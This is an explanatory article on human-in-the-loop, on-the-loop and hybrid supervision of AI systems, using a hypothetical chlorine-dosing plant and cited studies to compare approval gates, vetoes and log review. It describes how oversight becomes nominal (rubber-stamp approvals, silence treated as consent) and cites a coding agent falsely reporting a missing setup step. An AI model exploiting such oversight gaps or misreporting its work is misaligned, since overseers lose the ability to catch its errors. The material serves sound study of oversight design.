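# Human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and hybrid supervision of AI systems, and how to score partial supervision for risk

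## What does it mean for a person to supervise an AI system?

Human supervision of an AI system is any arrangement in which people watch, approve, correct or stop what the system does. With a human in the loop, the system waits for a person's input before it acts. With a human on the loop, it acts by default and a person can step in. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene while it runs. Many real systems are hybrids that use different arrangements for different functions or hours of the day. The vocabulary predates modern AI and comes from control engineering, where the loop was an actual part of the machine.

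### The control loop

A control loop keeps some quantity near a target. A sensor measures the quantity, a controller compares the measurement with the target and determines a correction, and an actuator (a pump, valve, brake or motor) applies it physically. The sensor then measures the quantity again, which closes the loop because the result of one correction informs the next. In an open loop, the controller sends commands without receiving feedback on their effects.

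A hypothetical water works serves a small town. A flow meter on the intake pipe measures how much raw water is arriving. A dosing pump injects chlorine solution to kill microbes, and an analyzer further along measures the free chlorine residual. The US National Science Foundation news item *Inexpensive monitoring process powered by machine learning could aid in water treatment* defines this residual as the concentration left once the chlorine has oxidized its target contaminants. An AI system reads the flow meter and the analyzer, selects a dose and commands the pump. The treated water goes to a storage tank, then to homes. One operator is on shift, with a screen that shows the readings and a switch that puts the pump under manual control.

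The concern is a chlorine overdose that reaches the homes. Too little chlorine is also dangerous because it lets microbes survive, so the operator cannot simply shut off the pump at the first doubt.

In an invented example of an overdose, water flows at 100 cubic meters an hour and needs 2 grams of chlorine per cubic meter, so the pump delivers 200 grams an hour. If the true flow drops to 50 but the flow meter sticks at 100, the same 200 grams go into half the water and the dose doubles. A working analyzer would show the excess, and the AI system would cut the dose. A broken analyzer is worse because, if its reading sticks below the target, the AI system keeps adding chlorine until the pump reaches its maximum, even though its decision step is working as designed.

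The design is close to current research. *Optimizing Chlorination in Water Distribution Systems via Surrogate-assisted Neuroevolution* (2026) proposes neural networks that control chlorine injection based on measured concentration and flow, while keeping residual chlorine within the limits set by the United States and other jurisdictions.

### From operator to supervisor

*Forty-five years of man-machine systems* (Sheridan, 2020) gives the history of how engineers came to model people as parts of control systems. Thomas Sheridan, a professor of engineering and applied psychology at MIT, did much of the later work himself. Tustin in Britain (1944) and James, Nichols and Phillips in the United States (1947) published the first models of a human operator inside a control system, for tanks and aircraft, using the same kinds of equations that engineers already applied to machines. Later models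 of this type could predict an operator's responses with 95% accuracy, at least on well-defined tasks. In 1965 McRuer and colleagues found that operators adapt to whatever they are steering, so that person and machine together behave in much the same way from one machine to the next. It therefore made sense to model the two together. The human is literally in the loop in such a system because the signal passes through the person, and the loop opens if the person lets go.

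Computers changed the person's place in the control loop. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, a workshop report for the US National Research Council, describe a computer that closes the loop through its own sensors and effectors (actuators), while human operators set the initial conditions, make occasional adjustments and receive information. They call this supervisory control, by analogy with a manager who gives staff general directions to turn into detailed actions and gets summaries back. The water works fits the strict definition because its loop closes many times an hour whether or not the operator is looking.

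Sheridan and Hennessy divide the supervisor's work into five steps. The operator plans (which chlorine residual to aim for this week), instructs the computer, monitors what it does and makes small adjustments, intervenes when something goes wrong, and learns from the episode to plan better. Monitoring and adjusting happen at very short intervals, while learning feeds back into planning only over long ones. Sheridan, in a short undated note (*Automation*), lists diagnosis as a separate function between monitoring and intervening. This matters at the water works because an operator who notices an odd chlorine reading still has to work out whether the pump or the analyzer is at fault, and the two call for different responses.

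Intervention can be very simple. In an example from the 1984 report, an elevator operator sees a passenger coming and presses the button that reverses the closing door. That operator sees the passenger directly, but Sheridan and Hennessy point out that in most supervisory control the supervisor sees and acts only through the computer, and so may not know whether the computer is responding to fresh feedback or following its instructions without any. They add that no supervisor can be aware of everything at once in a complex, semi-autonomous system. If the water works has only one analyzer, a fault in it misleads both the AI system and the operator.

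### Levels and stages of automation

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles, set out a scale of ten levels of automation at a time when people commonly spoke of a system as either automated or not. At level 1 the person does the whole job. At level 5 the computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level 6 it selects an action and tells the person in time to stop it. At level 10 the computer decides whether to do the job and whether to tell anyone. If an inattentive operator doesn't respond, the action is blocked at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6.

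Critics complained that the scale gave designers no guidance on how to use it. Sheridan replied in his later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, that the original study was never meant to provide any. A more practical problem is that the scale describes a whole system with one number. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split a task into four stages (acquiring information, analyzing it, choosing an action, carrying it out) and gave each stage its own level. The water works could then score high on acquisition and analysis, where no person touches the readings, and in the middle on choice, if the operator must approve any large change of dose. Parasuraman and colleagues also observed that automation changes what people do and does not merely replace them, so automating one stage also changes the human job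 in the others.

Treatment plants already occupy different points on this range. *Operators are building trust in machine learning recommendations at wastewater plants*, a Wastewater Digest article by two engineers at Jacobs, describes models that send recommended chemical doses to operators' phones, where the operator accepts or declines. That is level 5 or just below it, depending on who then changes the setting. At a plant in Pima County, Arizona, disinfection chemical feed rates fell by 49% and operators followed the recommendations nearly 100% of the time. The engineers credit these results to the model's grounding in the plant's own history. But operators who had stopped checking the recommendations would also accept nearly all of them, so the acceptance rate alone doesn't show whether they were still checking. In Woonsocket, Rhode Island, operators at first followed only about 40%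 of the recommendations on another chemical, so declining was a real option there.

RLTune, a learning agent that RLCore launched in 2026, is higher up the range. According to WaterWorld's *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization*, it can adjust chemical dosing by itself, while the operator can still take manual control. One founder, Ganesh Rao, says that "the operator is always in control" and that this should continue because the operator knows a football game will push up demand, which is information the agent lacks. The other founder, Martha White, promotes the tool by saying that people don't have time to sit at a terminal and change a dosing rate every five minutes. Both statements can be true, but the second weakens the first, because an operator who is free to do other work can still intervene but has fewer chances to notice when it is necessary.

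K-water, South Korea's state water company, goes further still. Its *AI Water Treatment Plant* lists autonomous operation among the core technologies of its Hwaseong plant, where it completed a pilot in April 2022. A summary of presentations from the Tokyo Metropolitan Government describes human involvement in the plant's AI-calculated chemical injection rates as minimal. The plant still has 25 employees, who work in teams of four. The word "minimal" doesn't settle whether any of them could stop a bad dose in time, which one would want to know when assessing risk.

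### Oversight and control

A scale of supervision levels places the person somewhere inside or outside a single loop. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) trace many of the known failures of this approach, such as lost situational awareness and misplaced trust, to its omission of a step: making sense of the situation before anyone makes a decision. They instead classify supervision arrangements by timing and purpose.

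They use "control" to mean operational measures that people or machines apply before or during operation to prevent a failure. Oversight happens after the event or at the level of policy and governance, and it detects failures, repairs them, or gives people reasons to avoid the next one. They call the two together supervision. At the water works, a hard cap on the pump's rate and a rule that the operator must approve each dose are both control. A monthly audit of the dosing logs is oversight, as is the water company's liability for a poisoned customer. The audit can't prevent the first overdose, but it may well prevent a second.

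The distinction between oversight and control is not always clear. Manheim and Homewood also recognize "active oversight", in which a person monitors a running system and intervenes. They discuss the human on the loop under that heading, even though such a person is trying to prevent harm in real time. They argue that this kind of oversight prevents harm only by triggering a control. They also concede that the classification depends on where one draws the system's boundary. A factory line with a human quality inspector can count as an automated process plus oversight, or as one larger system with a human in the loop. In either case, whoever runs the system should state what the supervision is for and how it achieves that purpose.

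Official texts often leave the meaning of human supervision unstated. The EU AI Act, the risk management framework of the US standards institute NIST and the AI principles of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, all rely on human oversight or control. Manheim and Homewood argue that such requirements risk entrenching vague or inconsistent meanings. Standards bodies then have to supply the meaning. If a rule requires oversight without specifying the kind, a company that audits logs once a month and a company whose operator approves every dose can both claim to comply, though only the second has someone in a position to stop an overdose. Even the second company has not shown that its supervision is meaningful. Manheim and Homewood hold that having a human in the loop is not enough to show this, because some designs include a person only to tick a box and give that person's judgment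 no real effect. They want the operator of a system to make a case for each risk, explaining which method addresses it, what conditions the method needs, how it can fail, and when someone will review it.

### Risk scores

A risk score combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. Many organizations rate each on a coarse scale, often from 1 to 5, and multiply the ratings, so an unlikely (2) but severe (5) event scores 10 out of 25. Autonomy mainly affects likelihood, because a supervisor who stops a fault in time prevents the harm. If faults that would cause an overdose occur *f* times a year, and the operator stops a share *c* of them before the water reaches homes, overdoses occur *f* × (1 − *c*) times a year. If one such fault occurs every two years and the operator stops nine in ten, the town can expect an overdose every twenty years, compared with every two years if there is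 no operator or the operator stops none. An early stop can also reduce severity, since fewer homes receive the water. Published scoring schemes differ in how much they lower the score for supervision, and scoring a supervised system as if it were fully autonomous amounts to setting *c* to zero.

The hard part is finding *c*. Manheim and Homewood ask for the speed of the failure, the severity of the harm and the ease of detection to be stated separately for every pairing of a risk with a supervision method. A single figure for the whole water works would mislead, because the operator might stop nearly every bad dose that shows up on the screen but none of those that a faulty analyzer causes.

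## What is the difference between a human in the loop and a human on the loop?

The number of bad doses the operator at the water works can stop depends first on what the pump does when the operator does nothing. Researchers have proposed a causal definition for AI oversight based on this distinction. A person is in the loop if the system's output cannot occur without their contribution, such as an approval, a choice among options or a missing piece of data. A person is on the loop if the output occurs by default and they can prevent, change or override it from outside the chain of causes that normally produces it.

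With a human in the loop, an AI system cannot proceed until that person acts. With a human on the loop, it proceeds unless that person intervenes. The test for which role a person has is what would happen if they were gone and everything else stayed the same. Suppose an AI system adjusts the dose a pump delivers, and the operator faints. If the system can no longer change the dose, the operator was in the loop. If it keeps changing the dose, the operator was on the loop only if they could have changed the dose themselves. An operator who can see the readings but has no way to affect the pump is out of the loop, however closely they watch.

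Both terms describe a person's position, regardless of how often the person acts or how good their judgment is. Each term applies to one function at a time, so the same operator can be in the loop for one decision and on the loop for another.

Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, use the terms in nearly this way for aircraft and spacecraft, and base the choice between them on how quickly decisions come. Human approval suits discrete decisions with long gaps between them, such as planning a trajectory, while human monitoring suits actions that come too fast for a person to approve each one. They also describe the reverse arrangement on the F-16 fighter, where the pilot flies while collision-avoidance software tracks the aircraft's position relative to the ground and takes over if a crash is imminent. The software is on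 the loop here because the pilot's commands take effect unless the software overrides them. By Hobbs and Li's count, the software has saved 13 pilots.

### Why a veto is not a weaker approval

*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) reprints Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale, which puts approval at level 5 and veto at level 6. This ordering makes the veto look like approval with slightly more automation.

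Practitioners also often place the two regimes on a spectrum of autonomy. In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), nearly all the practitioners agree that a human in the loop is the current default, and many expect a move toward a human on the loop. One, speaking about the energy industry, wants to build confidence in a system and then "incrementally release the human". *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026), on AI agents that write software, also uses a spectrum of autonomy.

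However, if the operator doesn't respond, the system withholds a dose that needs approval but gives one that is only subject to veto. Let *a* be the chance that the operator looks at a proposed dose before the deadline, and *d* the chance that an operator who looks at a bad dose recognizes and rejects it. If the dose needs approval, a bad one gets through only when the operator looks and misses the fault, which has probability *a* × (1 − *d*). If the operator has only a veto, a bad dose also gets through whenever the operator doesn't look, so the probability is 1 − *a* × *d*. The difference is 1 − *a*, the chance that the operator doesn't look in time.

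Suppose the operator looks half the time (*a* = 0.5) and, when looking, catches nine in ten bad doses (*d* = 0.9). Then 5% of bad doses pass the approval gate and 55% survive the veto. If the operator always looked, 10% would get through under either design. This calculation assumes that *a* and *d* stay the same when the design changes, which is doubtful. An operator who is interrupted for every dose will probably look more often, but may look less carefully by the hundredth request.

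A gate also blocks good actions when nobody responds, in the same proportion 1 − *a*. This may be tolerable in a bank, where a payment that nobody approves stays unpaid. But a gate is safe only where it is safe to leave things as they are, and that is far from certain with a running pump.

*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* objects to the ten-level scale on other grounds. Because the scale has one dimension, more automation always means less human control, so the paper proposes separate axes that let designers aim high on both. A gate shows that this is possible, because the AI system can do all the measuring and calculating and still wait for a person to press a button. But a second axis for the amount of control doesn't capture the change from approval to veto either, unless it records what happens when the person doesn't respond.

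### Supervision before, during and after an action

On-the-loop supervision comes in three kinds, which differ in when the person acts. In synchronous supervision, the operator watches the doses while the system is running and can cancel one or take over the pump. In asynchronous supervision, the person reviews outputs afterwards and corrects them or the system that produced them. In anticipatory supervision, the person sets limits or stopping conditions beforehand, and these constrain the system without further human action.

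Only synchronous supervision lets a person judge an individual dose and stop it. An anticipatory limit can block a dose at any hour, but the person who set it was deciding about a whole class of doses and never saw that one. Suppose the manager caps the pump at 300 grams of chlorine an hour. In the earlier example of the stuck flow meter, the dose doubles while the pump stays at 200 grams an hour, so the cap doesn't block it.

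Asynchronous review happens after the AI system has dosed the water, but it can sometimes still prevent harm. If treated water takes four hours to pass through the storage tank, an operator who checks the log every hour can close the outlet before an overdose reaches homes, but one who checks it every morning usually can't. To prevent a given harm, the interval between reviews plus the time needed to respond has to be shorter than the delay between the action and its effect. The company that supplied the AI system may also review its performance across many towns and withdraw a faulty version. That protects other towns, and this one in future, but does little about an overdose already in the tank.

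### Hard cases

Under the causal definition, an operator who must approve each dose change is in the loop even if they have pressed the button four thousand times without reading the number, because no dose changes without the press. The approval step ensures that someone is present, but not that they check the dose. In the terms used above, *a* is 1 and *d* is close to zero, so almost every bad dose gets through.

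It seems better to record separately that such an operator is in the loop and that the operator stops nothing. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), an assessment catalog from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, leans toward saying that the operator has dropped out of the loop. It warns that users who overestimate an AI application may stop supervising it properly, so that it runs with more autonomy than anyone intended. This describes the danger correctly, but using it as a definition would make the regime depend on how tired the operator is, and an inspector could no longer establish the regime from the design.

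Designers can at least choose which steps need the operator's attention. IMDA, a Singapore government agency, wants human approval at significant checkpoints in an AI agent's work, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions, and regular audits of the human oversight. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* found human approval in 36% of the loop designs it examined for coding agents, mostly where an action is destructive, financial, external or in a live system. The paper also cites evidence that users trust plausible-looking plans too readily, and concludes that checkpoints belong on irreversible steps rather than routine ones.

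An operator who has not touched the manual switch for a year is still on the loop as long as they could have used it. Whether they could depends on how much time they had and what they could perceive. A record of zero interventions doesn't help in judging the supervision, because it could result from either a faultless system or an inattentive operator.

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where human supervision was barely real. In March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode struck and killed a pedestrian, with an Uber employee at the wheel to take over if needed. The car's software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the collision, misclassified her for the next 4.1 seconds, and warned the driver 0.2 seconds before impact, which is about how long a person takes to react. The driver had been looking down for the last six seconds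 and took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit. A driver watching the road would have had some chance to brake, but one relying on the car's warning had none and was, for that purpose, out of the loop.

Some systems ask for approval but treat silence as consent. For example, an operator's phone shows "Approve new dose?", and if nobody answers within ten minutes, the pump changes the dose anyway. This is a switch despite its wording, because the dose can change without the operator. If the request expires and the dose stays the same, it is a gate. The two screens could look identical, so an assessor has to find out what the software does when time runs out. The same check exposes a cruder fake, where the system proceeds whatever the operator answers.

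### Definitions that count decisions or capabilities

Other definitions depend on how much the human is involved. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin et al., 2024), a catalog for people who write AI safety standards, defines a human in the loop as someone who influences most or all of a system's decisions throughout its operation. A human on the loop supervises, but the system usually works without their intervention. A human out of the loop rarely or never supervises or intervenes.

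In ordinary cases this gives the same answer as the causal definition, because a person who must approve every decision also influences every decision. The answers differ when approval covers only a few decisions. If the AI system adjusts the dose 300 times a day and the operator must approve the three largest changes, the operator influences 1% of the decisions, but those three can't happen without the operator's approval and may well be the ones that matter. The answers also differ when a badly tuned system acts by default and the operator overrides it most of the time. By the count, this operator is in the loop. Once engineers retune the system and the overrides stop, the same operator is counted as on the loop, although nobody has changed who can do what.

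Poretschkin and colleagues divide human oversight into four levels. Under "human control", the application only assists and people are involved in every decision. With a human in the loop, people are involved in most decisions. At both levels, the application needs human confirmation to complete a task. Their human on the loop is broader than someone watching in real time, since it includes people who can't intervene at every point but can correct a decision later. Their examples include an email spam filter and automated credit decisions. If nobody can override the decision afterwards, they classify the system as human out of the loop. Relying on later correction is sensible for spam, because a user who finds a real email in the wrong folder has usually lost little. It is not enough for a system that adds chlorine to drinking water, because people may drink the water before anyone corrects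 the dose. The catalog requires developers to specify what their chosen level means in practice and why it is appropriate, which would reveal this difference if they did it carefully.

Another usage defines the terms by what a human is able to do. *Human Agency and Oversight*, an online guide, repeats an EU expert group's 2019 definitions. Human-in-the-loop means that a human can intervene in every decision cycle, which, according to the guide, is often neither possible nor desirable. Human-on-the-loop means that a human can intervene during the design cycle and monitor the system in operation. Under these definitions, an operator with a veto button for every dose is in the loop, whereas the causal definition puts them on the loop.

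*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) groups the two regimes together as real-time oversight and extends the loop over a system's whole life, from requirements and design to governance. There may be good reasons to involve people at all those stages, but under this definition a drug pump supplier who promises "a human in the loop" could mean either an operator who approves each dose or a committee that met before the pump was installed.

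### Monitoring, endpoint action and involved interaction

Chiodo and colleagues ask how much a person can affect what a system computes, without relying on the loop metaphor. They model the AI system as an oracle machine, which in the theory of computation is a program that can stop at certain points, send a question to an outside source (the oracle) and continue with the answer. The human is the oracle. They assume only that the developer can't predict the human's answers and has to design the system to handle them, not that the answers are correct or even consistent.

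A question matters in this model if it is a "real query", meaning that different answers send the program down different branches, and those branches do not all lead to the same set of possible outputs. Asking for the operator's favorite color is not a real query if the dose is the same whatever the answer. The human can also answer with an emergency stop, which halts the program with no output, but this option does not make a query real.

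There are three kinds of setup. In *trivial monitoring*, the program makes no real queries, so the human can stop it but not otherwise influence the result. The program computes a total function, meaning that its value for every input is fixed without the human. In an *endpoint action*, the program makes one real query, at the end, and outputs the answer. This reduces the task to a single question for the human (a many-one reduction). In an *involved interaction*, the program makes more than one real query, possibly an unlimited number, and uses each answer to determine its next step (a Turing reduction).

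Chiodo and colleagues use a route planner to illustrate three kinds of human involvement. In trivial monitoring, the planner offers one route and the driver accepts or rejects it. In an endpoint action, it offers several and the driver picks one. In an involved interaction, the driver might say only that they want to visit a sibling, and the planner would ask when, with whom and with what luggage, and might end by advising them to take the train. A long exchange isn't always an involved one in substance. The answers to twenty fixed yes-or-no questions carry no more information than one choice from a list of 1,048,576 options, although only the questions are practical for a driver.

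This scheme differs greatly from the causal one when the operator can only accept or reject a dose. In the causal scheme, an operator who must approve each dose is a gate and so is in the loop. Chiodo and colleagues call the same operator a trivial monitor, which they equate with a human on the loop who can only stop the process. They give an operator with a veto the same label, because a program that halts without approval has the same possible outputs as one that halts when vetoed. If the AI system instead acts by default but the operator can enter a different dose, the causal scheme puts the operator on the loop. In the oracle model, that operator answers a real query, because the model includes interventions that nobody asked for.

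The oracle model shows how much of the person's judgment can enter the result, while the causal definition shows what happens when the person provides none. Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge that what prompts a human input matters for safety, though it doesn't affect the computation. What prompts the input may be the most important factor in a case such as an overdose at night.

They recommend involved interaction where possible, arguing that each real query reveals something of the machine's intermediate reasoning and gives the person another chance to correct it. They also note that long exchanges tire people and make it harder to establish whose contribution caused a bad result. At a water works that adjusts its dose every few minutes, a long conversation about each adjustment isn't practical, though one about the week's chlorine target might be.

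All of these labels are hard to verify. An assessor can easily show that a person is present, but has to analyze the whole program to show that the system always asks a real query. A developer can also technically pass the test by having the system ask questions that need no human, such as what one plus one is.

### Is there a loop at all?

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) argues that the loop is the wrong metaphor for most AI systems that make or support decisions. It refers to Sheridan's control diagrams, in which the path through sensors and actuators returns to where it began. A system that scores loan applications, by contrast, takes data from many places and doesn't normally send its scores back to them.

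Wilson and colleagues also find that people confuse two meanings of "loop". Keeping a colleague in the loop means passing on information, usually without expecting them to act. In a control loop, the person is expected by default to make a decision that changes what happens next. A company can therefore copy an employee in on its automated decisions, say that there is a human in the loop, and let customers assume that the employee controls those decisions. Wilson and colleagues call this humanwashing, by analogy with greenwashing. They accept that there is a real loop when a model learns from people's feedback, but point out that its purpose is to improve the model, not to oversee it.

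The causal definition doesn't depend on the loop metaphor. It applies to any process with an output, such as making a loan. A loan officer is in the loop if the money can't go out without their consent, and on the loop if it can but they can stop or reverse the payment. If they can't block or reverse the payment at all, neither label applies. Wilson and colleagues draw the same distinction when they ask whether a machine acts unless halted or requires a positive instruction.

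They treat this as only one of many dimensions, though, and the criticism still applies to the others. They also want to know what the person can see, when they can intervene and whether the intervention has any effect, and the causal definition doesn't cover how well any of that works. A supplier could accurately describe the four-thousand-press operator as a human in the loop and still be humanwashing.

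### Three versions of the dosing system

The water works has an actual control loop, and the operator can supervise it in three ways. In the approval version, the AI system proposes each change of dose, and the pump holds its current rate until the operator accepts. In the veto version, the screen shows each change for five minutes, and then the pump makes it unless the operator has cancelled it. In the log version, changes take effect immediately, and the operator reads the record the next morning and can then adjust the settings. The definitions classify these versions as follows.

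| Definition | Approval version | Veto version | Log version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal (gate or switch) | In the loop | On the loop, synchronous | On the loop, asynchronous only |
| Gipiškis and colleagues | In the loop | On the loop | On or out of the loop, depending on whether a daily check counts as rare |
| Poretschkin and colleagues | Human control or in the loop | On the loop | On the loop if the operator can still correct the result, otherwise out |
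| *Human Agency and Oversight* | In the loop | In the loop | On the loop |
| Chiodo and colleagues | Trivial monitoring | Trivial monitoring | Out of the loop during the night's run |

Suppose the AI system wrongly decides to triple the dose. If the operator is away from the desk, the approval version leaves the dose unchanged, while the other two triple it. With the invented figures used earlier, the approval version lets through 5% of such errors and the veto version 55%. The log version lets through all of them, except where the morning check comes before the water leaves the tank.

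The ranking reverses if the flow of raw water halves from 100 to 50 cubic meters an hour while every instrument works. The AI system correctly proposes to cut the chlorine from 200 to 100 grams an hour. The cut takes effect at once in the log version and after five minutes in the veto version. In the approval version, with nobody at the desk, the pump keeps delivering 200 grams an hour, so the dose rises from 2 to 4 grams per cubic meter and stays there until someone comes back. The overdose happens because the operator is in the loop but absent. An engineer could avoid this by requiring approval only for increases in the dose, or by having the pump scale its rate to the flow while a request is pending, though that scaling would be an automatic action without operator approval.

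## What makes a system hybrid, and how is its regime determined?

Requiring the operator's approval only for increases in the chlorine dose would prevent the overdose that occurs when no one is at the desk. The pump could still cut the dose without approval. A control regime is the rule that determines who or what must act, and who may intervene, before an action takes effect. The water works would be a hybrid system because it would have one regime for increases and another for cuts.

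People also use "hybrid" for other arrangements. A system can change regime over time, for example when an operator approves doses by day and the AI system acts by default at night. People and automated monitors can share the supervision, with software screening every dose and the operator seeing only the ones it flags. An operator can also come to understand the plant through the AI system's own predictions, which makes the operator's judgment hybrid. Only a split by function or by time makes the system itself hybrid. The other two arrangements concern the supervisor and can occur in a system with a single regime.

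### One car, several regimes

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026), which proposed the causal definitions of the two loops, uses a self-driving car to show why labels apply to individual functions. The car asks the driver to confirm each lane change, so the driver is in the loop for lane changes. It reroutes around traffic by default, but the driver can override the route, so the driver is on the loop for routing. Emergency braking happens too fast for anyone to correct, but if the driver can adjust how sensitive the brakes are, perhaps within legal limits, the driver exercises anticipatory supervision of braking.

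A manufacturer could truthfully advertise this car as having a human in the loop, because the driver approves lane changes. But that approval doesn't affect the brakes, so the label doesn't help anyone assess the risk that the car brakes hard for a plastic bag on a highway.

As with the factory line and its inspector, the label also depends on where one draws the boundary of the process. In Baum and Laux's example, the car can't make a journey unless the driver sets the destination. If the whole journey counts as one process, the driver is therefore in the loop throughout, even though the car does most of the dangerous things by itself. For risk assessment, it seems best to draw the boundary around the action that could cause the harm.

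One person can hold several of these roles at once, and the roles can conflict. For example, an operator who approved the last dose increase is also the person who should notice if it was a mistake. Baum and Laux suggest adding an independent reviewer at a higher level, or having the system show where the operator's judgment differs from an independent benchmark, but they don't expect either to remove the conflict. If only one operator is on shift, the independent reviewer is probably the manager who reads the logs.

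### Choosing a regime for each task

Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, match regimes to tasks in critical infrastructure such as power, transport and water. They distinguish four oversight modes:

- **Full automation** is for routine operation and for physical corrections that people are too slow to make, such as balancing the load on a power grid within milliseconds. The design has to include safeguards.
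- **Human on the loop** is for steady operation and predictive maintenance, where a person must be able to take over if the AI misreads a physical anomaly.
- **Human in the loop** is for restoring service and reconfiguring a network, where an error could do major harm.
- **Human in command** means that people set the goals, safety limits and thresholds for escalation, and the AI works only within them. Sharma and Pursiainen assign this mode to crises and disaster recovery, where someone has to answer politically and legally for the trade-offs.

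They argue that these modes should complement one another, with a system switching between them or running several at once for different functions. AI can fail when events go beyond its training, and people in a crisis suffer from stress, information overload and bias, so neither AI nor people are sufficient alone. This is a plausible argument from the crisis management literature, but they don't test a mixed arrangement against a uniform one.

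Their criteria can also conflict. They allow full automation for tasks that are low-risk or time-critical and require approval for decisions with serious consequences. When the flow halves, the dose has to change quickly and a wrong dose is serious, so both rules apply. Human in command can be combined with any of the other modes rather than being an alternative to them, because a manager's cap on the pump works the same way whether or not an operator approves each dose. In a crisis that nobody foresaw, the limits set beforehand may no longer fit, and someone has to be there to change them.

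Their examples for the water sector are robots that inspect pipes, tunnels and dams. They recommend a human on the loop for routine inspection and a human in the loop where a decision affects safety or continuity of service. A large change in the chlorine dose would therefore call for a human in the loop.

Government security agencies are more cautious about routine control. In December 2025, CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies, issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* with the NSA and agencies from several other countries. They advise operators to limit AI's active control of physical infrastructure without a human in the loop, and warn that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice. Where AI is already updating the control logic, they recommend using safety thresholds,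 readings from alternative sensors or changes of state to trigger human intervention. At the water works, this could mean letting the AI system adjust the dose freely within a narrow band and requiring human approval to go outside it.

### Regimes that change over time

If a system's regime can change, it needs a rule for when to switch. CISA and ASD's ACSC want operators to set performance and safety thresholds below which a plant goes back to a system without AI. The fallback can be automatic rather than a person. The water works could return to a conventional controller that doses in proportion to flow, needs no approval and is much easier to predict.

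*A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (Cheng and Cheng, 2026) describes a "hybrid operating mode" in which AI agents make most routine decisions and people handle exceptions. Four settings determine the regime: when to involve a person, who that person is, what they do (approve, correct or only monitor), and where the request reaches them. The channel can affect how quickly the person responds, since a request emailed at night may wait until morning, while a phone call may get an answer in minutes.

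They also propose relaxing approval over time. If people repeatedly approve similar actions, the system can take this as a sign that those actions are safe to automate. But as at the wastewater plants, a high approval rate doesn't show that anyone was checking. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its requests to run individual commands but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Anthropic takes the difference as a sign that many users approve commands by reflex, although most commands are probably harmless too. A rule that automated whatever people approve would remove the approval step where it had been stopping the fewest actions, without showing that those actions were safe.

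Users also change the regime themselves. A quarter of interactive sessions with the coding agent start in a mode that skips the requests. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users automatically approve everything in about 20% of sessions, and grant the agent more autonomy as they gain experience. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, reporting on the same Anthropic study, adds that experienced users interrupt the agent more often when something seems unusual. These users have moved from in the loop to on the loop, so the agent's design documents alone wouldn't show which regime a given user has chosen.

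### When to take back control

*When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) treats takeover and handback as a single optimization problem. The model has two regimes. In the human-directed regime, a person chooses the actions and how much effort to spend checking the AI's work. In the autonomous regime, a fixed AI policy chooses the actions, with only a small automatic safeguard. By the causal definition, the person is in the loop in the human-directed regime, and on the loop in the autonomous regime if they can take back control.

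The model assumes that errors come in clusters. In one recorded session, a coding agent tried to read a file at the wrong location, and three minutes later reported that a setup step was missing from code that contained it. Yan and colleagues call the first kind of error an action incident and the second a state incident. They model both with a Hawkes process, in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further events. In their simulations, the rate of each type of incident is

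μ + (1 − *e*) × *H*

where μ is a constant baseline, *H* is the fading influence of past incidents of both types, and *e* is the checking effort, from 0 to 1. Checking therefore weakens the effect of earlier errors but does nothing about the baseline.

One test of whether past incidents help to predict later ones used AgentLogs, a collection of recorded coding-agent sessions. It compared a model fitted with incident history to one fitted without it, on 78 later sessions containing 52 incidents. The model with history predicted the timing of incidents better by 10 nats (units of natural log likelihood), with a 90% interval from 3 to 17.6. Averaged over the 52 incidents, this makes each about 21% more likely under the model with history. History also improved predictions of failure on ODCV-Bench, where agents carry out multi-step tasks with competing goals.

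This evidence is suggestive at best. Only 23 of the 52 incidents followed an earlier one in the same session, and on a previous, smaller test set the interval for the gain included zero. Yan and colleagues call the analysis exploratory and note that hidden differences in task difficulty can also produce clusters. If one error leads to the next, checking early can prevent later errors, but if a difficult stretch of work causes them, the supervisor may need to stay until it is over.

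They then trained a controller in simulation to choose the actions, the checking effort and the urgency of switching. It maximizes the expected value of

*G* + *F* − *C* − *S* − (η/2) × *Q*

*G* is the reward for the project's final quality, and *F* is the reward for progress along the way. *C* is the cost of operation, including the person's checking, and *S* is the cost of switching. *Q* measures instability as the sum of squared fluctuations and squared losses, and η is how much the decision maker dislikes instability.

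Scores closer to zero are better. When a run began under AI control, the controller scored −93.6, compared with −98.1 for AI alone. When it began under human control, the controller scored −94.7, compared with −96.0 for a person who never handed over. A version of the controller without the record of when incidents had occurred scored −97.2 from the human start, so switching without that information was worse than never handing over.

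The controller was quicker to put a person in charge after incidents. Once a person was in charge and no new incidents occurred, it reduced the checking and became quicker to hand control back to the AI. In this model, a recent cluster of incidents can justify continued checking even after the quality of the work has recovered. The right amount of human control depends on how strongly errors lead to more errors. In runs that began under AI control, a person was in charge 46% of the time at the baseline strength, 1% at half that strength and 74% at 1.5 times the baseline.

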